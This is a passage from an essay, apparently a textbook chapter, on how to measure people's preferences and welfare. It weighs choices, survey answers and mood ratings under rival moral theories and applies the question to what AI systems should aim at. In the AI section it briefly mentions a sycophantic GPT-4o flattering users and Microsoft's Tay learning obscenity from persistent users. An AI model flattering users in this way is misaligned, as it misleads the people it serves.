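| Friends nearby or more pay (patients) | 14% | 2% |
| Interesting internship or useful one (students) | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange (students) | 3% | 2% |

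The commuting question offered a 10-minute drive with rent at 40% of income or a 45-minute drive with rent at 20%. In every scenario that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

Only 7% of the students said any such mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret one. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to predict it. Many people therefore seem to give up some happiness knowingly. But the choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the difference. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions,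 and 7.4 when separate groups did.

### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. They therefore want a method to measure experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels, and they value choices only as evidence of it. Dolan and Kahneman argue in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* that choices are poor evidence, because decision utility, the value inferred from choices, is unlikely to provide meaningful data about different experiences.

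Memories can be poor evidence too. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for a random half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and it significantly improved later ratings of the procedure. In related experiments, people generally chose to repeat whichever episode they remembered more favourably. A hospital that relied on patients' memories or choices could therefore cause more pain.

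Kahneman and colleagues instead add up how a person feels at each moment. Ten minutes of pain rated −3 per minute total −30, and five more minutes at −1 bring the total to −35. The longer episode is worse by this measure, though its milder ending may leave a better memory. Forecasts are also unreliable, because people underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances. A hedonist should therefore trust mood ratings made at the time over the predictions in the table. But in *Happiness fast and slow*, Frijters knows of no official evaluation of a policy's effect on well-being that uses a clear measure of momentary happiness.

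The usual objection to hedonism is that people care about more than their feelings. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience she wanted, and thought most people would refuse to spend their lives connected to it. People with serious chronic illnesses often report being very happy, yet agree it would be much better to be healthy.

A hedonist can reply that people sometimes want things that are not good for them, so no survey of what they want can refute hedonism. But this commits the hedonist to saying that a student who knowingly gives up some happiness for a sense of purpose has made his life worse. Kahneman and colleagues avoid this commitment by applying their measure only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant criterion. A colonoscopy is a good candidate because two procedures with the same medical result differ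 mainly in how they feel.

### Actual desires

On an actual-desire theory, it is good for a person to get what she in fact wants, even if she feels nothing or never finds out. If she wants her brother to be safe and he is, her desire is satisfied even before she hears the news. Mood ratings matter only to the extent that she wants to be in a good mood.

Choices and statements are both evidence of desire, and the theory gives neither priority. Tests for habit, temptation and flattering answers can show which is more accurate in a particular case. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes another way choices can mislead. Norma would be happiest if somebody else decided to give her a whole sum of money. If she has to divide it herself, she splits it equally because she would feel responsible for an unequal result. She would even turn down an offer to let the other person decide, because accepting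 would also make her responsible. A planner who went by her choices would wrongly conclude that an equal split is best for her.

The main difficulty for the theory is that people want things because of false beliefs. A thirsty hiker may want to drink from a stream she doesn't know is polluted. Fumagalli mentions the reply that satisfying an ill-informed desire can frustrate stronger ones, such as the hiker's desire to stay well. This reply is less convincing when people have adapted to deprivation. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's point that people with few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. A worker who has never expected a safe workplace may not want one enough to ask for it, and neither her choices nor her answers would show that anything was wrong.

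### Informed desires

On an informed-desire theory, a method should measure what a person would want after informed reflection, so it has to correct her false beliefs and let her deliberate before it records her preferences. The economist John Harsanyi required her to know all the relevant facts. Fumagalli defends a less demanding version, which requires accurate information and careful judgement but not complete knowledge. Critics of the more demanding version argue that a fully informed self might be so unlike the actual person that its wishes would be no guide to what is good for her.

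Analysts can disagree about what counts as a correction. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden discusses an experiment in which people valued the same investment described in two ways, such as $10 becoming $20 after ten years or $10 growing at 7.2% a year for ten years. Someone who doesn't understand compound interest may value these differently. The researchers, including Bernheim, treated such a person's answer to the first description as correct. Sugden objects that a final sum and a rate of return are like two languages, and neither is more correct.

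Sugden is right that failing a test on compound interest doesn't show how somebody reached her valuation. But if she wants the money to spend it, she can learn what she needs to know from the first description without any calculation, which is a reason to prefer that description.

An informed-desire theorist may not have to resolve every such dispute. Fumagalli notes that analysts can often find upper and lower limits on what something is worth to a person. If a woman's informed answers range from $30 to $50 depending on the question, a price of $20 is good for her, a price of $60 is bad for her, and only prices between $30 and $50 remain in doubt.

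A deeper objection is that even well-informed people can want things that do them no good. Gabriel mentions a person who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, at the expense of his health and relationships. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a train and wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, it is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life better.

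Because of cases like Parfit's, a survey analyst who wants to measure welfare has to separate what respondents want for themselves from what they want for the world. A respondent may, for example, have a strong, well-informed wish to save a wetland she will never visit.

### Objective lists and preferences as evidence

An analyst who accepts an objective list theory can measure the goods on the list directly. For the woman with the video app, the analyst might check how much she sleeps and how often she sees her friends. Gabriel thinks most people accept some core elements of well-being, such as health, security, education and social relationships.

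The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argue that preferences can be evidence of welfare, even though satisfying a preference is not what makes someone better off. If people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. On this evidential view, an economist can use choices to estimate welfare without first deciding what welfare is.

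The analyst has to check both that people's preferences aim at their own benefit and that people are good judges of it. A father who takes a dull job to pay for his daughter's education is not mainly trying to benefit himself, and someone comparing mortgages for the first time may be a poor judge. Sarch (2015) objects that Hausman and McPherson have not yet shown that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or the best evidence available. Their reliability probably varies with the decision. People get quick feedback on what they like for lunch, but may learn only after forty years whether they saved enough for retirement.

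The strongest objection to objective lists is that a woman's life can count as good because she has good health, a degree and many friends, even if she cares about none of them. The goods on a list also need weights, and people's circumstances affect the weights they give. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. The weights from a public survey would therefore depend on who answered it.

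### Autonomy and mutual agreement

Some people think individuals are entitled to make their own decisions, including bad ones. On this view, a choice has authority even if it is poor evidence of what would be good for the chooser.

Sugden reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people could agree on for their mutual benefit. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether you will want to spend the money on a cruise or on care, but you can already see that a larger pension is better. He argues that people likewise have an interest in having more opportunities, whether or not their choices are consistent. A planner who accepts this has to find out which options are open to people and then let them choose, but she doesn't have to estimate their true preferences.

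Sugden does allow rules that correct errors, if people accept that they make those errors. Most customers would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could welcome a regulator who makes companies display the important clauses. Fuel economy standards are harder to justify this way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports them partly because he thinks car buyers pay too little attention to fuel costs, even when a label shows the figures. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves agree, because the argument fails if they don't.

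This view also gives meta-preferences less authority. Sugden denies that a person must endorse her preferences on reflection to act autonomously. He would therefore have no reason to rank the woman's morning decision to set a limit above her evening decision to lift it.

That example also exposes a weakness in Sugden's criterion, because someone who expects to give in to temptation may want fewer options later, and might pay for a limit that she can't lift at night. Sugden concedes that he says little about such people in his book, and that he was perhaps too casual in doubting how common they are. Critics have also argued that having more options is not enough. *Taking psychology seriously* argues that his criterion makes too little use of what psychologists know about people's sense of agency.

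### A better-paid job with a longer commute

Nadia has spent a month doing the same job at each of two offices, and must now choose one. The near office is 15 minutes from home and pays £40,000. The far office is an hour away and pays £50,000. She chooses the far office, although she said in a survey that the near one would give her a happier life. During both months she rated her mood on a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 is neutral.

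| Part of a working day | Near office | Far office |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 hours at 2.0 | 8 hours at 2.0 |
| Travel | 0.5 hours at −1.0 | 2 hours at −1.0 |
| Other waking hours | 7.5 hours at 3.0 | 6 hours at 3.2 |
| Total (hours × mood) | 38.0 | 33.2 |

The higher salary makes her free time slightly more pleasant, but she has less of it. Over five days she loses 24 points. To make up for this, the extra money would have to raise her mood by 0.75 points in each of the weekend's 32 waking hours.

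Nadia also believes she will be £10,000 better off at the far office. Tax will take about £3,000 of that and train fares £4,000, which leaves £3,000. Suppose she would choose the near office if she knew this.

| Theory | Office it supports | What could reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Near | Much happier weekends at the far office |
| Actual desire | Far | Evidence that she chose it only to please her manager |
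| Informed desire | Near | Learning the true gain and still wanting the far office |
| Objective list | Near, because she has 7.5 more hours a week for sleep, family and exercise | Debts that £3,000 a year would clear |
| Autonomy or mutual agreement | Far, because she chose it | A change of mind |

Her survey answer doesn't conflict with her choice, because the survey question was about happiness, not which office she wanted. For a hedonist, her answer adds little to the mood ratings. An adviser who respects her autonomy can still tell her about the train fares, and if she then changes her mind, every theory in the table supports the near office. If she keeps to the far office because she wants to save for a bakery of her own, informed desire supports the far office and hedonism the near one, and better measurement will not resolve the disagreement.

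### Comparing strengths of preference between people

When a decision affects several people, utilitarians favour the option with the greatest total well-being, so they need to know how much each person gains or loses on a common scale. Rankings do not provide this, just as comparisons of chatbot answers did not show how much each rater cared.

Scores from the logit model measure the strength of each person's preference relative to how inconsistently that person chooses. Suppose a council repeatedly asks three residents whether an empty plot should become a library or a car park. Ann picks the library 95% of the time, while Ben and Cara each pick the car park 75% of the time. In the model, the difference in utility between the two options is ln 19 (about 2.94) for Ann and ln 3 (about 1.10) each for Ben and Cara, or about 2.20 together. The library wins if the analyst adds up the scores, but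 Ann's higher score may reflect more consistent answers rather than a stronger preference. Measuring preferences in money has a different bias, because rich people can offer more than poor people for something they want less.

Reports of experience may be easier to compare between people. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people share a neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant, which gives everyone's scale the same zero. A shared zero does not show that one person's 3 feels the same as another's, but other evidence suggests that people use such scales in similar ways. In the colonoscopy research, doctors' ratings of patients' overall discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own. For another 53 patients, an observer estimated discomfort every minute, and the average of the observer's worst and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later ratings. These correlations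 would probably have been lower if each patient had used the scale in their own way. However, pain during a medical procedure is often visible, and an observer would find career satisfaction much harder to judge.

Moral theories differ in which comparisons they require. A utilitarian adds up gains and losses, so needs to know whether Ann would gain more from the library than Ben and Cara combined would lose. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off also needs to know which of the three is worst off to begin with. Sugden's approach requires neither comparison, because he compares people's opportunities and doesn't add up their welfare.

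### Leaving some preferences out

Harsanyi proposed correcting preferences for misinformation and excluding "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Gabriel adds a related worry about preferences about how other people live. If an AI system counted everyone's disapproval of a neighbour's sexuality, for example, it could restrict the neighbour's freedom.

A method must then reveal why people want something as well as how much they want it. Clicks and rankings rarely show why. If a resident opposes a hostel for refugees on her street, she may dislike the extra traffic or the refugees. The analyst could ask her about a hostel that brings no extra traffic, or about a school that brings as much as the original hostel would. If she accepts the school but rejects the hostel even when it brings no extra traffic, traffic is not her main concern, although she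 may still have other legitimate reasons.

Some philosophers resist such exclusions when the goal is to measure an individual's welfare. They argue that what is good for a person is a separate question from what is morally good, so a malicious person may benefit when a rival fails. An analyst who agrees can include malice when measuring the person's welfare and leave it out when deciding policy. To do both, the analyst must record malicious preferences separately, because a single score for each option combines them with the rest.

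### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that people have different preferences as consumers and as citizens. He asked his students about a ski resort that Disney had planned to build in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would like to ski there, but nearly all opposed building it. Sagoff concluded that a survey of what people would pay measures what they want as consumers, but environmental policy should follow the judgements they reach as citizens after public debate.

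Votes and purchases often differ in this way. In 2008, about 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on keeping hens in small cages, although most eggs Californians bought came from caged hens. The same person with the same preferences could sensibly buy cheap eggs and vote for the ban, because one shopper who pays extra for better eggs hardly affects how farmers treat hens, while a ban affects every farm.

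The experiment with TikTok users raises the same difficulty. Students wanted money to quit the platform on their own but would have paid for everyone on campus to quit. This could be a citizen's judgement that the platform is bad for the university, or a consumer's wish not to be the only one left out. To test Sagoff's claim properly, researchers would have to keep the consequences the same and change only whether people choose as consumers or as citizens. They could offer everyone the same package of higher prices and better conditions for hens, describing it as a purchase to a random half and as a law to the rest.

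Sugden accepts a distinction between "electoral" and "market" preferences. He finds it credible that residents of a small town might vote to protect their traditional shops and still shop at a new hypermarket. He addresses his own advice to people in their market role, but he doesn't claim that either type of preference has more authority.

Whether to ask people about their own lives or about society depends on what the answers will be used for. An analyst who is adding up benefits to individuals needs to know what people want for their own lives. If respondents instead state what they think society should do, the analyst will count a moral judgement as a personal benefit. A government that wants to know which law its citizens would accept should ask them about the law.

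### What an AI system should aim at

Developers of AI systems face the same choice of target. Gabriel sets out six possible aims for an AI system that acts for one person. The table adds the evidence each aim would require.

| Aim | Evidence the developer needs | One of Gabriel's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | The user's words | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold |
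| Follow expressed intentions | Her words and their context | She may intend something harmful or ill-informed |
| Satisfy revealed preferences | Her choices | People sometimes choose what harms them, and their everyday choices reveal little about emergencies |
| Satisfy informed preferences | Her choices or statements after correction | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt others |
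| Promote her interests | Facts about her health, relationships and other goods | Stealing may be in her interest, but she is not entitled to steal |
| Follow moral values | What she or her society believes is right | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel prefers the last aim, because moral principles can combine several of the others. For example, an AI system could follow the user's instructions unless doing so would harm somebody else. He thinks developers need a fair way of choosing principles that people with different beliefs could accept, and that they don't have to discover the true moral theory first.

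*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong starting point. According to the paper, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and a reward model leaves most of this out. It gives each answer a single score, as though people could always trade one value against another at a fixed rate. Someone choosing between an honest answer and a kind one may have no such rate. Preferences also change over time and differ between situations, so it is unclear which ones an AI system should match.

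Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects agree on those standards. A developer could then ask raters whether an answer is what a good assistant would give, not just whether they like it. This question might have helped with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, since a user can enjoy flattery and still think a good assistant would avoid it.

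People may also disagree about what a role requires. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of AI in hospitals, where nurses may be trained to focus on care of the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis. A developer who pooled their answers could miss this difference. It would be better to ask each group separately and have the groups work out a common standard.

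## Whether using a moral theory to choose begs the question

A moral theory can give an analyst a reason to prefer one method, but many people measure preferences because they don't want to rely on one. If the operator of the video app decides that only feelings matter and sets the woman's limit by her mood ratings, she could complain that the operator has imposed its own view of a good life on her. She could also call the reasoning circular, since the operator set out to learn what matters to her and began by assuming the answer.

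Economists have tried to avoid both complaints. Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, explains that since Pareto they have mostly judged policies by people's own preferences rather than by what a planner thinks is good for them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, points out that economists who equated well-being with getting what one prefers could let individuals decide what made them better off. He thinks findings in behavioural economics undermine this approach. If a person's choices change with the form of the question, an economist who wants to defer to her must first decide which choices to defer to.

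The approach was never quite neutral. As Woodford adds, economists took the relevant preferences to be the ones people express in the marketplace. That is already a choice of method, and someone who cares most about things no market sells has reason to object to it.

The charge of circularity is also too strong in many cases, because a theory can determine what evidence to use without determining the result. If the operator goes by mood ratings, the woman's own moods still determine whether she gets more videos. But some theories rule out many more results in advance. Anna Alexandrova notes in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* that researchers who measure well-being by mood can never find that a tortured artist is doing well. If a researcher believes that only virtuous people can flourish and builds this into her measure, she will find low well-being among sociopaths whatever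 they feel or say. Presenting that result as evidence for her theory would be circular.

### Armstrong's case for a theory of values

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can distinguish preferences from errors from behaviour alone. Armstrong argues in five steps that nobody can choose between methods without some theory of what human values are.

1. In everyday situations, the methods roughly agree. Someone who regrets a purchase will usually complain about it and avoid repeating it, so her feelings, words and behaviour all give the same answer.
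2. A powerful AI system could put people in situations unlike any they have known. We would want some of these changes, such as an end to absolute poverty.
3. In such situations, people's choices, statements and regrets could all point in different directions.
4. A rule for deciding between the methods would have to select the one that best matches people's values in the new situation.
5. Nobody can apply that rule without an account of what those values are.

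Armstrong compares the methods to weather instruments in a town that has only bright sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are so closely linked there that any one can stand in for the others. But they are four different things, and they stop being so closely linked once the town has rainstorms, cloudy days or a meteor strike. Then it makes no sense to ask which instrument is right until someone says what they want to know.

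He adds that the methods also fail in ordinary life. Some Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose in 1919, so their play was a poor guide to what a team usually wants. People do not always state their values honestly in court or in political debates, and they pay to be frightened by films. We usually recognise such exceptions, much as the townspeople might learn to ignore their instruments at weekends. But nobody has a clear principle for identifying them, and people disagree about some.

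The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that an analyst needs a complete theory. A gardener worried about frost can know that she should check the thermometer without having a theory of the weather. Likewise, a hospital choosing between two colonoscopy procedures that have the same medical result may need only the premise that less pain is better.

Anyone who relies on a theory of values also has to choose it over other theories. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, Armstrong locates a person's preferences in her mental models, meaning what she pictures as the better option. He chose mental models because choices and statements can both be wrong, and people who knowingly lie say something different from what they picture. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers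 Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, object to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that most people have nothing close to a complete model of their own values. They reviewed the work of 22 authors and found contradictory theories, some locating values inside the brain and others holding that values appear only in behaviour. They concluded that the field needs a further theory to choose among these, so Armstrong's question arises again about theories of value.

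### Leaving the answer to idealised people

One objection to Armstrong's argument is that we could leave the theory to better judges. An AI system would simulate a group of people in ideal conditions and let them work out what human values are. The objector asked how we could expect to do any better ourselves if their answer had no connection with human values.

Armstrong replied that the process could go wrong in ways we can already describe. Social pressure could distort the group's thinking, or the strange environment could change its members for the worse. Since we can imagine the process giving a wrong answer, we can't define human values as whatever answer it gives.

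The objector answered that the idealised people could anticipate these failures too, and could isolate parts of the process and inspect them from outside. Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because one can answer any problem by saying that wiser versions of ourselves would deal with it. They might miss a problem that he had noticed, or notice it only after they had altered themselves. Including many more people would make an oversight less likely, but would also create more opportunities for harmful social pressure.

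Another participant suggested a compromise, which Armstrong accepted. We would need to think enough beforehand to give the group the critical considerations, but we would not need a finished theory. Someone must still decide who is in the group, what they know and how long they deliberate.

### Decisions that designers cannot avoid

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) argues that the designers of any AI system meant to follow society's views must decide whose views count, how to measure each person's views, and how to combine them before the system can learn anything. They can't leave these decisions to the system, because how it made them would depend on the same three decisions. Baum compares this to how women in the United States first got the vote. Men voted to give it to them, so the result depended on who could already vote.

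A self-driving car illustrates the first two decisions. If it learns how to drive only from its passengers, it may go faster and pollute more, harming everyone outside the car. In one study that Baum cites, differences in programming changed such cars' energy efficiency by 13% per mile. Suppose the owner is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will go fast, while one that follows her answers about how she should drive will save energy. Designers could easily build either one and claim that it follows her true view.

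The choice of measure can greatly affect the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which the annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity. A loss of $1,000 in ten years counts as about $610 today at a rate of 5%, about $1,860 at −6%, and nothing at an infinite rate. The studies asked about different things, including money and health, but Baum attributes much of the range to differences in procedure.

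The third decision is difficult even when everyone's views are clear. Three people can each rank three options sensibly, and majorities can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Designers can also make this decision without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, which in effect gave more weight to people who sent more messages, and a small group of persistent users taught it to be obscene.

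*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of current practice, arguing that developers' standard way of training models on human feedback largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people's differing preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) is more optimistic, because the theory of group decisions includes tools for preventing circular and contradictory results. But those tools help mainly with combining views, and the car's designers can't use them to decide whether to record the environmentalist's driving or her answers.

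Baum concludes that designers who consult society still impose some of their own values, though they may impose fewer. No default is neutral, but some are less intrusive than others. A setting that the woman can see and change imposes less on her than one she can't. But the lack of a neutral default does weaken the objection to using a moral theory, because an analyst who refuses to use one will still favour some values over others, perhaps without realising it. Alexandrova describes a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant that "cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means", without realising that this was a position on what is good for people and not a definition.

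### Adjusting theory and cases to each other

An analyst who can't avoid value judgements needs a way to justify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes John Rawls's proposal, which is the dominant approach in moral philosophy. A person starts with the judgements she makes about cases when she is informed, calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that would explain them, and where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less convincing after considering the arguments. She has reached reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree.

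The operator of the video app could begin with the principle that it should follow what people do. It then considers a man who gambles online every night and begs his friends to stop him, and judges that an app should not offer him more gambling. So it changes the principle to following what people say when they are calm. It then considers a student who says he wants documentaries but turns each one off within a minute. The operator might decide to follow calm statements only if people act on them when it is easy to do so. Or it might leave the principle unchanged and keep offering him documentaries.

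This procedure can also become circular. Suppose the operator defends its principle with the theory that people lose self-control late at night, but believes the theory only because it disapproves of late-night viewing. The theory then adds no support for the principle. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore required background theories to have some independent support. For example, evidence that people return late-night purchases more often than other purchases would support the theory without relying on the operator's disapproval of late-night viewing.

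Reflective equilibrium assumes that considered judgements deserve some initial trust. Critics reply that consistent beliefs can still be false, and that people who start with different judgements may end with different principles. The encyclopedia cites a study in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and expertise did not reduce the effect. An analyst who turns to this method because survey answers depend on wording may therefore face the same problem. Defenders say that people can use such findings to correct their judgements, but this requires knowing which version of the question distorted the answer.

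Armstrong has a different objection. He told the Future of Life Institute that very simple preferences reach equilibrium easily, so searching for consistency may remove preferences that people would be sorry to lose. The woman's preferences would be easier to reconcile if she cared only about sleep, but they would no longer be hers. This is another reason to let her keep two conflicting answers.

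### Premises that rival theories share

An analyst may not need to choose a moral theory if all the plausible ones support the same method. Alexandrova recommends checking for this agreement first. For example, good measures of child well-being are meant to capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and more connected to other people. If they do, people who value pleasure, satisfaction with life or objective goods can all accept them. Rawls similarly hoped that people with different religions and philosophies could support the same political principles for different reasons.

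Almost any moral theory probably implies that an analyst should discard careless answers and correct false beliefs about what a setting does. Many theorists can also treat preferences as fallible evidence of what is good for someone, although Sarch argues that even this premise needs more support. Such premises can settle disputes caused by a misleading screen or a badly worded survey.

Premises that both sides accept are much less useful when the moral theories themselves conflict. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Later research has qualified the second finding, but a government that accepted both would get opposite answers about whether growth made its richer citizens better off, depending on which measure it used. It could not choose between the measures using only shared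 premises.

The analyst could instead report a separate result for each theory, such as "if well-being is pleasure, the limit makes her worse off". Alexandrova attributes the idea behind such conditional claims to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted to keep value judgements out of science. She objects that there is no natural point at which to stop adding theories. Some traditions identify well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state, and a researcher who leaves these out has judged them less plausible. Separate results still help someone who has to decide, because they show how much depends on the theory, but the operator can apply only one limit on a given evening.

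### Weighing theories by credence

An analyst who is unsure which theory is right could give each one a credence, the probability that it is correct, and choose the method with the best expected result. Suppose the woman's mood ratings suggest that she should watch as much as she likes, while her considered answer supports a one-hour limit. The operator gives hedonism a credence of 60% and an informed-desire theory 40%, then estimates how good the result of following each method would be under each theory.

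| Theory | Credence | Follow her mood ratings | Follow her considered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Informed desire | 40% | 2 | 12 |
| Expected value | | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The expected value of following her mood ratings is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and that of following her considered answer is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.4. Following her considered answer has the higher expected value even though the operator thinks hedonism is more likely to be right, because the two options differ by 10 according to the other theory and by only 4 according to hedonism. Following her mood ratings would have the higher expected value only if the operator's credence in hedonism rose above 10/14, or about 71%.

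This calculation assumes that a point means the same in both rows, but neither theory provides a way to convert between pleasure and satisfied desires. If the operator changes the units by halving the numbers in the second row, the options keep the same order under informed desire. But the totals become 6.4 for the mood ratings and 6.0 for the considered answer, which reverses the choice of method.

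The operator could put both theories on the same scale by scoring the better option as 1 and the worse as 0 in each row. But with only two options, the choice would then always follow the more credible theory, regardless of how much was at stake. The same difficulty arose when some raters used more of a seven-point scale than others.

Some theories don't fit in such a table. A person who thinks the woman has a right to decide for herself may deny that any amount of pleasure could outweigh that right. If the operator represents the right as an infinite value, even a 1% credence in it will overwhelm every other theory. Baum describes the same problem with people's "protected" values, which they refuse to trade for anything. Two such values can conflict, and capping their strength would misrepresent the people who hold them.

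The operator must also choose where the credences come from. If it uses its own, the woman can again complain of imposition. If it instead uses the share of its users who accept each theory, it is no longer estimating which theory is right, since a theory that 40% of users accept could still deserve a credence of 5% or 90%. Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* distinguishes combining moral considerations from combining the views of different people.

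Weighing by credence is most useful when the result stays the same under large changes in the credences and exchange rates. If the considered answer wins under every combination that the operator finds reasonable, the arbitrary choice among them doesn't matter. If it wins only under some, exact figures make the result look more precise than it is.

### A fair public procedure

Alexandrova thinks that when choosing a measure means choosing between conflicting values, the people affected should help choose. Her example is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national well-being and asked whether anything was missing and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was right. The final list included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with life expectancy and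 educational achievement.

The statisticians dealt with much of the disagreement among experts by including as many items as was practical. This suits a regular report on how the country is doing, but it doesn't help a minister whose policy would raise life expectancy and lower life satisfaction, because somebody still has to decide how much each counts. The online questionnaire was also voluntary, so the people who answered it may not have been typical.

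Alexandrova proposes going further by adapting deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public hears from experts and discusses a question in small groups with a trained moderator. The groups would include scholars of well-being, researchers who measure it, officials who use the results, and people whom the results could affect. She admits that this would be expensive and might not work.

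This answer assumes that a fair procedure can make a decision legitimate even for people who disagree with it. It is circular in its own way, as Baum (2024) discusses in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. Somebody must decide who takes part, what they are asked and how to count their answers, and the procedure can't make those decisions before it exists. The researcher Mahendra Prasad calls this the democratic imposition problem. Organisers can also rig the result, for instance by asking loaded questions or inviting only their allies.

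When what people say conflicts with what they do, a deliberative poll may favour what they say, just as a survey might if it asked the woman which result should count. The organisers could reduce this bias by showing participants how well each method has worked in past cases, including some in which people said one thing, did another and were later glad they did.

The case for a public procedure is strongest where one policy must apply to everyone, as with national statistics, and weaker for settings that users can change for themselves.

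### Choosing a theory for the result it gives

Each of these answers leaves room for judgement, which an analyst can use to reach the result they wanted. Baum (2020) notes that designers could select the measure they think gives the better outcome. For example, a company that sells advertising may be easily persuaded to respect users' choices when those choices keep people watching, and a campaigner against social media may be as easily persuaded to favour considered judgement when it supports their case.

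The danger grows with the number of defensible criteria. Suppose there are five, and each independently has an even chance of favouring more viewing. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Real criteria overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company that can choose its criterion after seeing the results will usually find one that suits it.

As a safeguard, the operator could fix its criterion before comparing viewing time with survey answers, by writing down its target, which answers it will exclude, and what it will do if the methods disagree. Alexandrova describes a similar standard of impartiality. Under it, once researchers have made their value decisions about measures, methods and the strength of evidence they require, values should not affect whether they accept a hypothesis.

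She also points out its limits. An analyst who writes a theory down in advance can impose a bad one just as firmly, and researchers sometimes learn what matters from their results. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being partly because they knew what had happened to orphans raised in institutions. Reflective equilibrium likewise depends on being free to revise a principle after seeing what it implies.

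An analyst can keep some of that freedom by developing the criterion on old cases and committing to it before looking at new ones. If a result later prompts a change, they should publish the verdict under both the old criterion and the new one, and test the new one on fresh data. The operator should revise the criterion if it discovers that half its users misread the survey, because that discovery would have been just as relevant if the survey had favoured more viewing. The discovery that a one-hour limit would cost it advertising revenue is not a reason to revise the criterion, because it isn't evidence about what the woman wants.

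## Combining methods instead of choosing one

The operator of the video app may not have to choose one method, because it could use the woman's viewing and her survey answers together. This works well when both are noisy measurements of the same preference, but it can give badly wrong results when one method relies on a false assumption about how she behaves.

### Averaging two estimates

Suppose the operator wants to know how many videos the woman wants on an ordinary evening, and estimates the number once from her viewing and once from a survey. If both methods have that number as their target, neither is biased, and their errors are unrelated, the operator can use a precision-weighted mean. This weights each estimate by one over the square of its standard error (the typical size of its error). For estimates x₁ and x₂ with standard errors s₁ and s₂,

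pooled estimate = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

pooled standard error = 1 / √(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

If the estimates are 8 and 6, each with a standard error of 2, the pooled estimate is 7 with a standard error of 1.41. The 95% interval runs from about 4.2 to 9.8 and contains both original estimates.

Now suppose the estimates are 10 and 4, with the same standard errors. The formula gives the same result, 7 with an interval from 4.2 to 9.8, but this interval excludes both estimates. The operator would be confident that both methods were wrong and that the true value lay between their estimates.

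This happens because the formula assumes the standard errors are correct and ignores the gap between the estimates. If both methods were sound, a gap of six or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so a bias is a more likely explanation. If autoplay inflates her viewing, the true number may be near 4, and if she gave the survey a flattering answer, it may be near 10. The operator could estimate the error from the gap itself, which gives a standard error of 3 and an interval from about 1 to 13. This interval reflects the uncertainty better, but its most likely value is still 7, which is a poor estimate of what she wants because the true number is probably near 4 or 10.

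### Treating all feedback as choices

Averaging requires both methods to produce the same kind of number, and often they don't. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to combine very different kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never saw a list. The probability that she picks option c from the set C is

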